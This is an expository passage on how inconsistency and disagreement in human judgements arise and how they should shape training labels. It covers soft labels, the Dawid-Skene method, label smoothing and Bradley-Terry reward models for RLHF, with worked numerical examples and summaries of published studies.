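The study probably overstates how often people change group. Verheyen and colleagues picked categories in which earlier work had already found two groups, and they acknowledge that other categories may show less of this. A few random slips may also have moved some students from one group to the other, though the students who changed group tended to fit one group clearly in the first session and the other clearly in the second. Even in these categories, about four fifths of the cases with changed answers involved no change of group. A shift in how strict the student was,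 or randomness, is the likelier explanation for those.

Telling people why they are being asked to classify something may not make them settle on a single criterion. In an experiment Hampton reports, some people classified borderline items after reading an elaborate scenario and others classified them without one. The scenario did not reduce disagreement or inconsistency, so developers should not assume that a paragraph of background will make annotators consistent.

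### Whether people know when they are unsure

Some inconsistency might come from forcing people to choose. If the questionnaire allowed it, a person who knows that chess is a doubtful case could say "unsure" both times instead of guessing and giving different answers.

Hampton and colleagues tested this idea with 32 students and 150 statements about general knowledge, category membership, and the students' own lives. Half the students had to answer "true" or "false". The other half could also say that they were not 100 per cent sure either way, and were told to choose "true" or "false" only when certain. All the students answered again a week later.

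Three options give people more ways to change their answer than two, so comparing the rates of change directly would be unfair. The researchers therefore merged "unsure" with "false" and measured how often people switched between "true" and the merged category. They then merged "unsure" with "true" instead, repeated the measurement, and averaged the two rates.

| Kind of statement | Consistent with two options | Consistent with three options |
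|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 82% | 90% |
| Category membership | 82% | 81% |
| The student's own life | 88% | 86% |

The extra "unsure" option made answers more consistent only for general knowledge. Students who answered "unsure" about a fact did so again a week later about 80 per cent of the time, but only about half the time when the question was whether something belonged to a category. A larger experiment with 62 students and 132 category items confirmed that the option made no difference to category judgements, which were 83.2 per cent consistent without it and 83.6 per cent consistent with it.

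A third experiment included ethical beliefs and personal aspirations. Again, the "unsure" option made people more consistent only about general knowledge. This matters to anyone who collects moral judgements, although the authors warn that they had no way to choose a representative sample of statements from each area.

In the threshold model, people who can say "unsure" need two cut-offs, one between "yes" and "unsure" and another between "unsure" and "no". If their impression of chess varies from week to week, it can cross either cut-off as easily as it could cross a single one. When asked about a fact, people often have nothing in memory to weigh up in either week, so they can say "unsure" both times.

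People's uncertainty about borderline cases behaves very differently from ignorance of facts, which may suggest that these cases involve no hidden fact. An epistemicist could reply that people always have plenty of relevant information about chess, and that weighing it up is unstable whether or not a boundary exists. It is safer to conclude that an "unsure" button can identify annotators who lack information but will not remove the inconsistency from judgements about concepts.

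### Errors that are not independent

The calculations so far assume that the random part of each answer is independent of the random part of the next. In *Noise in Cognition*, Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues argue that this is often false, and that much of the noise comes from thinking itself rather than from the senses or slips of the hand.

Choices between gambles are useful for measuring randomness in judgement because people can read the odds and prizes clearly. When two gambles are about equally good, people reverse their preference on roughly a quarter of repeated trials. When one gamble is better in every respect, studies have found reversals on only about 2 to 5 per cent. Accidentally pressing the wrong button can't alone explain this difference, because it would happen equally often in both cases.

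The evidence against independence comes mainly from tasks in which people produce many estimates in a row. In one, participants tried to press a key every three seconds, a thousand times, without feedback. Each estimate tended to resemble those before it, and the resemblance persisted over long stretches of the experiment, whereas independent errors would have scattered evenly around each person's average. Most changes from one estimate to the next were small, but very large ones were more common than in a normal distribution. Large changes also tended to follow large changes.

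Sanborn and colleagues explain these patterns as mental sampling. Suppose somebody asks you how likely rain is on a random day in England. You can't review every day you remember, so you call a few to mind and count the wet ones. If you think of five days and four were wet, you might say 80 per cent. On another occasion, three of the five might be wet, and you might say 60. Each memory also tends to lead to a similar one, perhaps from the same holiday, so successive samples are not independent. The researchers show that an algorithm that searches in this way, with small steps and occasional big jumps, produces much the same patterns as people.

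Correlated errors make averaging less effective. If any two of a person's n answers have errors with correlation r, the average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.3, ten answers are worth only 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth 3.3. (Real correlations fade with time, so spacing the questions out helps.) Ten people whose errors are unrelated are still worth ten. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore usually ask more people once, apart from the repeats needed to measure consistency.

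Mental sampling also makes it harder to separate noise from systematic error. A small sample depends on where it starts, and Sanborn and colleagues use this to explain why people's estimates stay too close to the first number they considered. This process produces random variation, but if everyone starts from the same number, averaging their estimates won't remove the resulting error.

The theory might apply to "sport" too. A person who happens to think of football first may then think of rugby and running, and judge chess by its lack of physical effort. On another day they may start with snooker. Their answers about chess, darts and billiards would then all change together, and the mixture model would classify this as a change of criterion. If so, a change of criterion would not be sharply distinct from a correlated error. This is a conjecture, because most of the evidence concerns estimates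 of time, price or probability. Sanborn and colleagues point out that yes-or-no answers reveal much less about the form of the noise.

If the conjecture is right, a person's changes of mind carry information. Someone who calls chess a sport four times out of ten may be showing how evenly the considerations are balanced for them. Recording the average as 40 per cent would keep that information, but rounding it to "not a sport" would lose it.

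### Professionals and annotators

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein applied a similar approach to professionals in their book *Noise*. Executives at one insurance company expected two underwriters who priced the same policy to differ by about 10 per cent. The typical difference was 55 per cent, as when one underwriter quotes $7,250 and another quotes $12,750.

The book divides this kind of variation into three parts. Level noise is the difference between people who are generally strict and people who are generally lenient. Stable pattern noise comes from lasting reactions to particular kinds of case, such as those of a judge who is unusually harsh on fraud but not on theft. Occasion noise is variation within one person, for example between a good day and a bad one. When the parts are independent, their squares add up:

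total noise² = level noise² + stable pattern noise² + occasion noise²

These correspond closely to differences in cut-off, differences in criterion, and changes within a person. The first two look random only because a defendant or customer does not know who will handle the case.

An audit cannot measure occasion noise if each professional judges each case only once. In a sentencing study that the book discusses, 208 American federal judges chose sentences for 16 imaginary cases. Level noise was about as large as all the remaining variation. But each judge sentenced each case only once, so the remaining variation mixed the judge's lasting views about certain crimes with the effects of that day.

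The labels used to train AI systems usually have the same limitation, since each annotator sees each item once. Developers can easily fix this by showing annotators some items again a few weeks later. Suppose that, when labelling messages as abusive or not, two different annotators disagree 24 per cent of the time. If annotators also change 20 per cent of their own labels, about five sixths of the disagreement comes from annotators being inconsistent with themselves. If they change only 4 per cent, about five sixths comes from lasting differences between annotators, and the developer should find out what those differences are before taking a majority vote.

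The ratio of the two rates matters more than either rate alone, because both rates depend on how many easy items the collection contains. If the developer added an equal number of messages that nobody could dispute, both rates would halve, to 12 and 10 per cent in the first case, but their ratio would still be five sixths. A report that annotators were "90 per cent consistent" would then sound reassuring, even though they were no more consistent on the difficult messages.

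The test does not need many repeats. If 12 per cent of 500 repeated labels changed, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way, or somewhat more if a few annotators supplied most of the labels. It makes sense to repeat mainly items that people disagreed about the first time, because clear items will show almost no changes. The developer should then compare the rate of change with the disagreement between annotators on those same items.

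### Matching the pattern to a diagnosis

Several causes can operate at once, and some patterns fit more than one of them.

| Pattern in the answers | Likely diagnosis | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree with themselves almost as often as with one another | Random variation within people | It may be error, or indecision about a borderline case |
| People repeat their own answers, and stricter people's lists fit inside more lenient people's | Lasting differences of cut-off | Nothing here shows that one cut-off is correct |
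| People repeat their own answers but rank the items differently | Lasting differences of criterion | A few items may account for the whole difference |
| A person accepts more or fewer items the second time, in the same order | A change of cut-off | A passing mood could do the same |
| A person's answers about several related items change together | A change of criterion | Correlated errors can look similar |
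| People repeat "unsure", and having the option makes them more consistent | Missing information about a fact | The result depends on which items the researcher chose |
| Nearly everyone gives the same answer both times | A clear case, or a systematic error that everyone shares | Only evidence from outside the group can tell these apart |

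## Training on labels from people who disagree

Whatever the reason people disagree, a developer has to turn their answers into numbers before training. Suppose seven of ten annotators label a blurred photograph "cat" and three label it "dog". The developer can turn these votes into at least four different labels.

The majority vote gives a hard label of 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", and the soft label is 0.7 and 0.3. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of the majority label, say 0.1, and divides it equally among all the categories, so half of it goes back to "cat":

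cat = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × ½ = 0.95

That leaves 0.05 for "dog".

The fourth label takes the noise view literally. Suppose the animal is either a cat or a dog, both were equally likely beforehand, and each annotator is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Each vote for "cat" then multiplies the odds by four, and each vote for "dog" divides them by four. The three "dog" votes cancel three of the "cat" votes, and four remain:

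odds in favour of "cat" = 4⁴ = 256 to 1

This probability of 0.996 depends heavily on the assumptions. If the annotators are right only 60 per cent of the time, it falls to 0.84. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a lead of four votes is worth roughly one independent vote, and the probability is about 0.8.

The soft label estimates how often people call this photograph a cat. The 0.996 is instead the chance that the animal is a cat, a number that makes sense only if there is a correct answer.

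### How the label steers the model

Classifiers usually learn by reducing a loss called cross-entropy. If the label gives "cat" a probability of y and the model gives it q, then

loss = −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q)

Each training step moves the model's score for "cat" in proportion to y − q. The score rises while q is below y, falls while q is above it, and stops changing when the two are equal. The table shows the loss on the photograph for three possible answers from the model.

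| Label for "cat" | Loss if the model says 0.70 | If it says 0.95 | If it says 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, 1 | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Soft label, 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 1.39 |
| Smoothed label, 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Independent 80% annotators, 0.996 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

With the soft label, a model that is 99 per cent sure has more than twice the loss of one that is 70 per cent sure. With the majority label, the model can always reduce its loss by becoming more confident, because the probability it gives that label never quite reaches 1.

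A developer can also show the model all ten votes as separate examples, which is called repeated labelling. Seven examples push q up and three push it down, and they balance at 0.7. The model also learns about 0.7 if a thousand similar photographs each get one label from a randomly chosen annotator, since about 700 of the labels will be "cat". But if nine annotators vote on each photograph and the developer keeps only the majority label, about 900 of the thousand labels will be "cat", and the model will learn 0.9. Paying for more annotators and then taking a majority can therefore make the model worse at estimating how much people disagree.

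### Estimating the truth and the annotators together

How often each annotator is right is usually unknown. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without an answer key. They were dealing with doctors who may record different answers after questioning the same patient. Their algorithm implements the noise view, and the documentation of Stan, a program for statistical modelling, calls it a "noisy-measurement model".

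The method assumes that every item has one true category. Each annotator has a table of habits, called a confusion matrix, which gives the chance of each answer for each true category. An annotator might call 90 per cent of cats "cat" but also call 30 per cent of dogs "cat". The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Use the vote shares as provisional probabilities, so the photograph starts as 0.7 of a cat and 0.3 of a dog.
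2. Estimate each annotator's habits from these fractions. If the photographs an annotator has seen contain 50 cats in total, and the ones that annotator called "cat" contain 45, the annotator recognises 90 per cent of cats. Estimate how common cats are in the same way.
3. Recalculate the probabilities for every photograph, multiplying the chances of the votes as above but using each annotator's own habits.
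4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This works without an answer key because accurate annotators tend to agree with one another more than careless ones do. After a few rounds, the votes of accurate annotators count for more.

The result can differ from the majority's choice. Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* with two categories, where annotators A and B choose category 1 and C chooses 2.

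| | If the item is in category 1 | If it is in category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| How common the category is | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Chance that A answers 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Chance that B answers 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Chance that C answers 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |

Category 1 has two of the three votes, but its probability is only 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 0.11. This is partly because category 1 is rare. If the categories were equally common, its probability would still be only 0.34, because A and B often choose category 1 by mistake and C rarely misses it.

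### Where the method goes wrong

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states two of the method's assumptions: annotators behave the same way throughout, and their errors are independent once we know the true category. Hard items violate the second assumption. For example, Passonneau and Carpenter mention a collection of news texts in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names. The method counts such agreement as evidence of accuracy.

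AI annotators have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of AI judges whose errors were so correlated that nine of them were worth about two independent ones. On one set of sentence pairs, the Dawid-Skene method did worse than a simple majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that the method can also give wrong labels a high probability, so a developer can't rely on low probabilities to identify its mistakes.

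The original method takes no account of how difficult an item is. An extension called GLAD does, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88 per cent of the time when β is 1, but 55 per cent when β is 0.1. So GLAD can attribute a split vote to a blurred photograph rather than to bad annotators.

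The estimated habits can also be too extreme. According to *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, the usual algorithm often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. If it estimates that an annotator never calls a dog "cat", one "cat" vote from that annotator rules out "dog", however the others vote.

The most serious problem for fuzzy concepts is the assumption that each item has one true category. Suppose a hundred annotators split 70 to 30 on an image that is halfway between a cat and a dog. If each is right 80 per cent of the time, the algorithm gives odds of 4⁴⁰ to 1 in favour of "cat", which is practically certain, and more votes in the same proportion would raise the odds further. A developer could notice the problem, because 80 per cent accuracy should produce about 80 correct votes, and 70 is unusually few. But the only explanations the model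 allows are bad annotators or, in GLAD, a difficult item. *AGORA* (2026) makes the related point that a model of ratings with a few true classes is misspecified if quality varies continuously.

The method also gives less weight to a minority that uses a different criterion or avoids an error most annotators share. It finds the answer that best explains the votes, which is the truth only if its assumptions hold.

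### The same doubt about every item

Label smoothing doesn't need several annotators. It starts from a hard label and makes it less extreme by the same amount for every item:

| Votes for "cat" and "dog" | Majority | Smoothed by 0.1 | Soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.7 |
| 6 and 4 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.6 |

A model trained on smoothed labels learns to be less confident in general, but it doesn't learn which photographs people disagree about or which categories they confuse. With ten categories, the label for this photograph is 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the others, so "truck" gets the same probability as "dog". Despite its name, label smoothing doesn't average over similar cases, as a learner does when filling in the boundary of "tall".

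This uniform doubt is exactly right in one situation. Suppose a single annotator labels each photograph and picks a category at random a tenth of the time. With two equally common categories, half of these random picks are correct, so each label is right with 95 per cent probability, which is the probability that the smoothed label assigns. The same doubt would make no sense for a photograph on which ten people agreed.

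The evidence on whether smoothing helps with random label errors is mixed. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) reports that Lukasik and colleagues (2020) found that smoothing counteracts such errors, partly by correcting labels, while Wei and colleagues (2021) found that it can make a model less robust when errors are very common. A simple calculation suggests why it can do harm. If 40 per cent of clear pictures of cats are wrongly labelled "dog", the average label for "cat" is 0.6 when it should be 1. Smoothing by 0.5 lowers it to 0.55, which makes labels that were already too uncertain even more so.

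*An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derived an optimal amount of smoothing and confirmed in experiments with noisy labels that one exists. It did not establish whether smoothing helps when the labels contain no errors.

*Evaluation protocols for historical script classification* (2026) compared these options on old manuscripts, using an expert's graded judgements of the handwriting. It measured the distance between the model's probabilities for the regional style and the expert's, where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. On 97 pages in a transitional style, this distance fell from 0.290 with hard labels to about 0.2 with several kinds of soft label. A model that predicted the graded scores directly came closer to the expert than one trained with label smoothing of 0.1, but only by 0.025. These results are suggestive at best, because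 the 97 pages came from just 16 manuscripts and one repeat of the soft-label training gave no significant improvement.

### From error to information

Machine-learning researchers long treated disagreement as something to remove. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, describe how this changed. In 2019, Peterson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained on soft labels from many annotators performed better on pictures unlike those in training. Uma and colleagues (2021) treated disagreement as informative and also found that soft labels worked well. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, called plausible differences between annotators "human label variation" to distinguish them from mistakes.

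Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026; first posted November 2025) go further in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, arguing that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target. They trained pairs of small classifiers, one on soft labels and the other on hard labels, and repeated the training ten times. They tuned some settings separately for each classifier and kept everything else the same. One dataset contained sentence pairs, which annotators labelled by whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. The others contained texts rated for politeness and pictures that people often confuse.

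| Data | Annotators per item | Accuracy, hard → soft | Divergence from people's answers, hard → soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 100 | 51.8% → 55.3% | 0.367 → 0.319 |
| Politeness | 6.7 | 52.0% → 52.0% | 0.430 → 0.361 |
| Pictures | 50 | 78.5% → 78.1% | 0.596 → 0.406 |

The divergence is the measure D, used earlier to compare "around 40" with "between 10 and 70". Singh and colleagues report an average reduction of 32 per cent, but in the figures above only the pictures have a reduction that large. The reductions for sentence pairs and politeness are 13 and 16 per cent, so the average of the three is about 20.

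The soft-label models' uncertainty also corresponded more closely to disagreement among people. Its correlation with the annotators' uncertainty rose by 61 per cent on average. For sentence pairs the correlation more than doubled, from 0.13 to 0.28, but the model's uncertainty was still a poor guide to which pairs people would disagree about.

These results support training an imitator on soft labels, but they don't show that the disagreement was legitimate. Training on soft labels directly minimises the divergence, so we should expect it to fall even if the dissenting votes were careless. The soft-label models' higher accuracy on sentence pairs is more interesting, because accuracy was measured against majority answers, the kind of label the hard-label models were trained on.

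### Better labels or softer labels

Another problem with many experiments like these is that ten new votes on a picture may show that its old label was wrong. If a model trained on the new soft labels does better than one trained on the old labels, the improvement may come from these corrections rather than from the softness of the labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated the two effects in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* by also training a model on the new majority labels.

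Researchers recruited 480 people to label images of digits, with about six people per image. For each digit from 0 to 9, they answered "yes", "no" or "unsure". Some images were handwritten, and others were blends of two digits that an AI had generated and labelled. The new votes changed the most popular label for about 3 per cent of the handwritten images and 33 per cent of the blends.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each step added, as a range across three small neural networks.

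| Images | Old labels → new majority labels | New majority labels → soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, annotators agreed | −0.9 to +0.6 | +1.2 to +1.9 |
| Handwritten, annotators disagreed | −0.4 to +1.7 | +0.9 to +4.9 |
| Blended, annotators agreed | +9.0 to +14.8 | +4.0 to +7.1 |
| Blended, annotators disagreed | +0.7 to +4.4 | +4.4 to +6.3 |

Correcting the labels therefore explains most of the gain for blends that people found clear, but little of the gain for images they disagreed about, which often had no clear majority label to correct to. For handwritten images, many of the gains were small compared with the variation between training runs.

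Soft labels made a bigger difference to the probabilities. For images of handwritten digits that people disagreed about, the best network's divergence from their answers was 2.21 with the old labels, 1.66 with the new majority labels and 0.67 with soft labels. For images they agreed on, majority and soft labels did about equally well. Soft labels therefore helped mostly where treating disagreement as noise would discard information, and about six annotators per image were enough to get this benefit. The experiment used only digits and small networks, and purely visual ambiguity may be simpler than disagreement about what is "abusive" or "wrong".

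The handwritten digits also show why a developer has to choose the target first. If someone was asked to write a 7 and most people read it as a 1, the old label records what the writer meant and the new one records what readers see. A machine that sorts post needs the old label, while a model that imitates readers needs the new one.

Soft labels from a machine may be a poor substitute for people's votes. The networks trained on the AI's probabilities for the blends were almost as confident about images that people found doubtful as about clear ones. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) had three AI models annotate social-science texts and used the results in statistical analyses. Keeping the models' probabilities instead of their top answers gave more accurate estimates in only five of nine comparisons. When they corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels, the probabilities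 did better in all nine.

### Comparing fourteen training methods

Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 ways of training on labels from people who disagree in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*. They used small and large language models, six ways of scoring the results, and six datasets on subjects from hate speech to legal problems.

The simplest methods, repeated labelling and soft labels, did best. Each beat majority voting in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and score. Most of the exceptions involved scores that count only the top answer, or an unusually small Arabic dataset with three annotators per text. More elaborate methods, such as training a separate predictor for each annotator and averaging the results, generally did worse. One method, which trained only on the annotation the model gave the highest probability, did worse than majority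 voting on several datasets.

Repeated labelling and soft labels pull a model towards the same probabilities, but repeated labelling did better with the large model on two datasets. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from being free to fit one vote at a time, but have not tested this. Repeated labelling also takes much more computation, because a dataset with 100 votes per item becomes 100 times larger.

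### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

Soft labels keep mistakes as well as legitimate differences. Gruber and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should not decide in advance whether variation is signal or noise. They point out that the usual practice is circular, since people infer from annotators' disagreement that a task is subjective, then treat the disagreement as legitimate because the task is subjective.

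They also distinguish a probability from a distribution over probabilities. Seven votes out of ten and 70 out of 100 give the same soft label, but the ten votes are compatible with a true share from about 0.4 to 0.9, while the hundred narrow it to about 0.6 to 0.8. A soft label based on a few votes is therefore a noisy measurement of the true share, even if nobody made a mistake.

Researchers can find labelling mistakes by asking annotators to reconsider their labels. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a short explanation for every label. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had given it to a sentence pair rejected their own explanation for it.

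In one pair, the text says that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the claim is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators said that the text leaves the claim open, one that it supports the claim, and one that it contradicts it. The last two later rejected their own explanations. A soft label from the original votes would be 0.5 for "leaves it open" and 0.25 for each of the other answers, but only "leaves it open" remains after the rejected answers are removed.

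Annotators upheld 1,712 of their 1,933 explanations, or 89 per cent. Of the 878 different labels the items had received, 129 turned out to be errors, leaving 749, an average of 1.5 per item. The data contained many mistakes, but removing them left plenty of disagreement. The method isn't perfect, because people can defend a mistake or give up a reasonable answer. Two of the other annotators accepted the explanation for "contradicts" that its author had rejected.

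*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data under two definitions of error. When an error meant departing from the consensus, the odds of one were about nine times as high for ambiguous items. Differences between items almost disappeared when an error meant rejecting one's own earlier answer, but differences between annotators were large. The researchers conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single truth, which seems too strong. In their analysis of who accepted whose explanations, the variance between items was about four times the variance due to particular pairs of annotators understanding each other. There were also only four annotators, and, as the researchers acknowledge, two people may agree consistently because they share a bad habit.

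### Choosing a label

The choice depends on the diagnosis and on whether the developer wants to predict the truth or what people say. For a model that imitates people, the soft label is usually right even when some of the votes are mistakes, because people will keep making those mistakes. The table is for developers who want the right answer, if there is one.

| Diagnosis | Suitable label | The seven-to-three photograph |
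|---|---|---|
| Independent slips around one correct answer | Majority vote, or Dawid-Skene if annotators differ in accuracy | 1, or 0.996 if everyone is 80% accurate |
| Random slips, and only one vote per item | Smoothing that matches the error rate | 0.95, if the one vote is "cat" and 5% of labels are wrong |
| An error that most annotators share | A label from outside evidence | Whatever the owner or a clearer picture shows |
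| Lasting differences of criterion | A separate label for each annotator or group | 1 for seven people and 0 for three |
| A borderline case | Soft label | 0.7 |
| Some mistakes among legitimate differences | Soft label without the withdrawn votes | 0.78, if one person withdraws "dog" |

A developer who doesn't yet know why annotators disagree should store each vote with an identifier for the annotator, because any vote-based label can be calculated from these records later. If training can't wait, the soft label is usually the safer choice. If there is a correct answer and most annotators found it, a model trained on soft labels will still tend to rank that answer first, though with less confidence than it could have. If the case is borderline, training on the majority vote discards the disagreement altogether. However, low confidence can create extra work for people. A system that asks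 a person to check every photograph with more than a 5 per cent chance of error would send this one for checking at a confidence of 0.7, but not at 0.996.

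## Training on people's choices between two options

A chat assistant's answers don't fall into a few fixed categories, so developers often ask people to compare answers instead of labelling them. For example, when a user asks how to remove limescale from a kettle, the model writes a brief answer (A) and a detailed one (B), and a rater picks the better one. A separate model, called a reward model, learns from such choices to score answers. Developers then tune the chat model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the chat model on the choices without a separate reward model, but makes the same assumption about how people choose.

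### One scale for everybody

That assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen when the scores are equal, 75 per cent when its score is 1.1 higher, and 90 per cent when it is 2.2 higher. Fang, Han and colleagues explain in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) that the formula describes raters who add random noise to each score and choose the answer with the higher total. The formula closely resembles Thurstone's model but assumes a slightly different noise distribution.

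The disturbances have the same typical size for every answer and every rater. If 75 raters choose A and 25 choose B, then under this model all 100 share a scale on which A is better, and random disturbances outweighed the difference for 25 of them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calls the imaginary person with this shared scale a "mythical user".

Now suppose that A wins only 60 per cent of the time. The fitted difference is

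r_A − r_B = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

Two different populations would produce this figure. In one, nobody cares much about length, and each rater would pick the brief answer about six times in ten. In the other, 60 raters out of 100 always want the brief answer and 40 always want the detailed one. A model that always gives the brief answer does little harm in the first population. In the second, the model should find out what the user wants, or give the brief answer and offer more detail.

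As with chess, we can't distinguish these populations by their soft label, but we can by asking everyone again. About half of the undecided raters would change their answer, and none of the firm ones would.

Tuning can then turn a small lead into near certainty. If the model originally gave A and B equally often, and λ is the weight of the penalty for changing its behaviour, the tuned model favours A by odds of

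e^((r_A − r_B) / λ)

With λ at 1, the model gives A 60 per cent of the time. With λ at 0.1, the odds of A are almost 60 to 1, so the 40 people who wanted detail get it about once in 60 answers.

### Separating the scores from the noise

A natural remedy is to let the noise vary, so that an answer can have both an average score and a spread. With normally distributed noise, and s_A and s_B as the spreads, the formula becomes

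P(A chosen over B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

If A leads B by 1 and their spreads are 3 and 4, A wins 58 per cent of the time. Doubling the lead and both spreads leaves that percentage unchanged. The unit is therefore arbitrary, as it was in the threshold model of "sport", and Fang and colleagues prove that no number of choices can determine it. Bradley-Terry avoids the problem by fixing the size of the noise, but disagreement can then appear only as a smaller lead. An answer that divides people sharply can get the same score as one that everybody finds mediocre.

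Fang and colleagues solve this by asking two more questions about each answer: whether it passes a low standard, and whether it passes a high one. If the standards are at 0 and 1 on the scale, an answer that passes the low one 84 per cent of the time and the high one 50 per cent of the time has an average of 1 and a spread of 1. An answer that passes them 69 and 50 per cent of the time also has an average of 1, but its spread is 2.

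In one test, a small reward model trained on ordinary choices picked the better answer in 72 per cent of a standard set of comparisons. Adding a spread without the extra questions raised this to only 73 per cent, while adding the questions raised it to between 78 and 82 per cent. However, other AI models answered the extra questions, so some of the improvement may come from what those models had learned.

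### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

So far we have assumed that people tend to choose what they value. If raters instead tend to choose the answer they value less, and we also reverse the sign of every score, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts the same choices.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this result. It describes a person as a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Any behaviour fits a rational planner with one set of values, an anti-rational planner with the opposite values, and a planner that ignores values altogether. Even knowing what the person would do in every situation would not rule any of these out.

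Their poker example is less extreme. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that his hand is even stronger. Alice makes the same call in both cases, although her values are opposite and her beliefs differ.

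Simplicity is a poor guide to the correct explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Reversing both the values and the planner adds only a few symbols, so explanations that give a person opposite values are almost equally simple. Some absurd explanations are also among the simplest, such as that people value exactly whatever they do. A sensible explanation is longer because it has to include details about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

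This is another problem for the argument from noise to simple rules, which assumes we already know which part of a judgement is the error. We cannot identify the error by simplicity alone. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which values are plausible and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

Armstrong had earlier tried to separate noise, bias and preference in *Goal completion*, whose example is an AI watching a pilot approach a space station in a rocket. The rocket responds too weakly 5 per cent of the time, so a pilot who wants to dock should start braking early. Instead, the pilot accelerates. Perhaps the pilot doesn't want to dock, pressed the wrong control, or overconfidently planned as if the rocket always responded perfectly.

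The pilot's next moves help to decide between these explanations. A pilot who made a slip will try to undo it at once, while an overconfident pilot will carry on and then manoeuvre frantically near the station. On flights where the rocket happens to respond perfectly, the overconfident pilot docks without frantic manoeuvres, which suggests that the pilot doesn't simply have a taste for them.

Favouring simple explanations can mislead the AI in this example too. If the pilot brakes gently twice instead of hard once, the simplest explanation may be that the pilot tried to brake hard and the rocket responded weakly. The AI would then mistake a real dislike of hard braking for noise. More flights would correct this, but only because the AI assumes that the pilot is a mostly competent person trying to dock.

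Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well a person's biases can be learned under such assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that we already know what the person wants in some of the tasks. In simulated navigation tasks, learning the person's biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them planned so inexactly that the resulting errors outweighed this gain.

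Biases can even help reveal what people value. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever they value, so their route reveals little. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so their route shows which reward they prefer.

It seems safe to assume that raters don't usually pick the answer they like less, but that isn't enough to explain every pattern in their choices. For example, raters as a group tend to favour long answers, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Diverging Preferences* (2024), and we cannot tell from their choices alone whether they value the detail or mistake length for quality.

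### An accidental voting rule

Even if every rater chooses perfectly, the standard method can go wrong when raters want different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, their term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the training data, such as who the rater was. They prove that when there is hidden context, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others.

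Suppose the model also writes a very long answer about the kettle (C). Sixty raters prefer shorter answers and rank them A, B, C. The other 40 want detail, but not that much, and rank them B, C, A. Each pair comes up equally often:

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average (Borda count) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, brief | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 1.24 |
| B, detailed | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 1.55 |
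| C, very long | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | 0 |

A beats both rivals, but B gets the highest score. The fitted model predicts that 58 per cent of raters will choose B over A, when in fact 60 per cent choose A.

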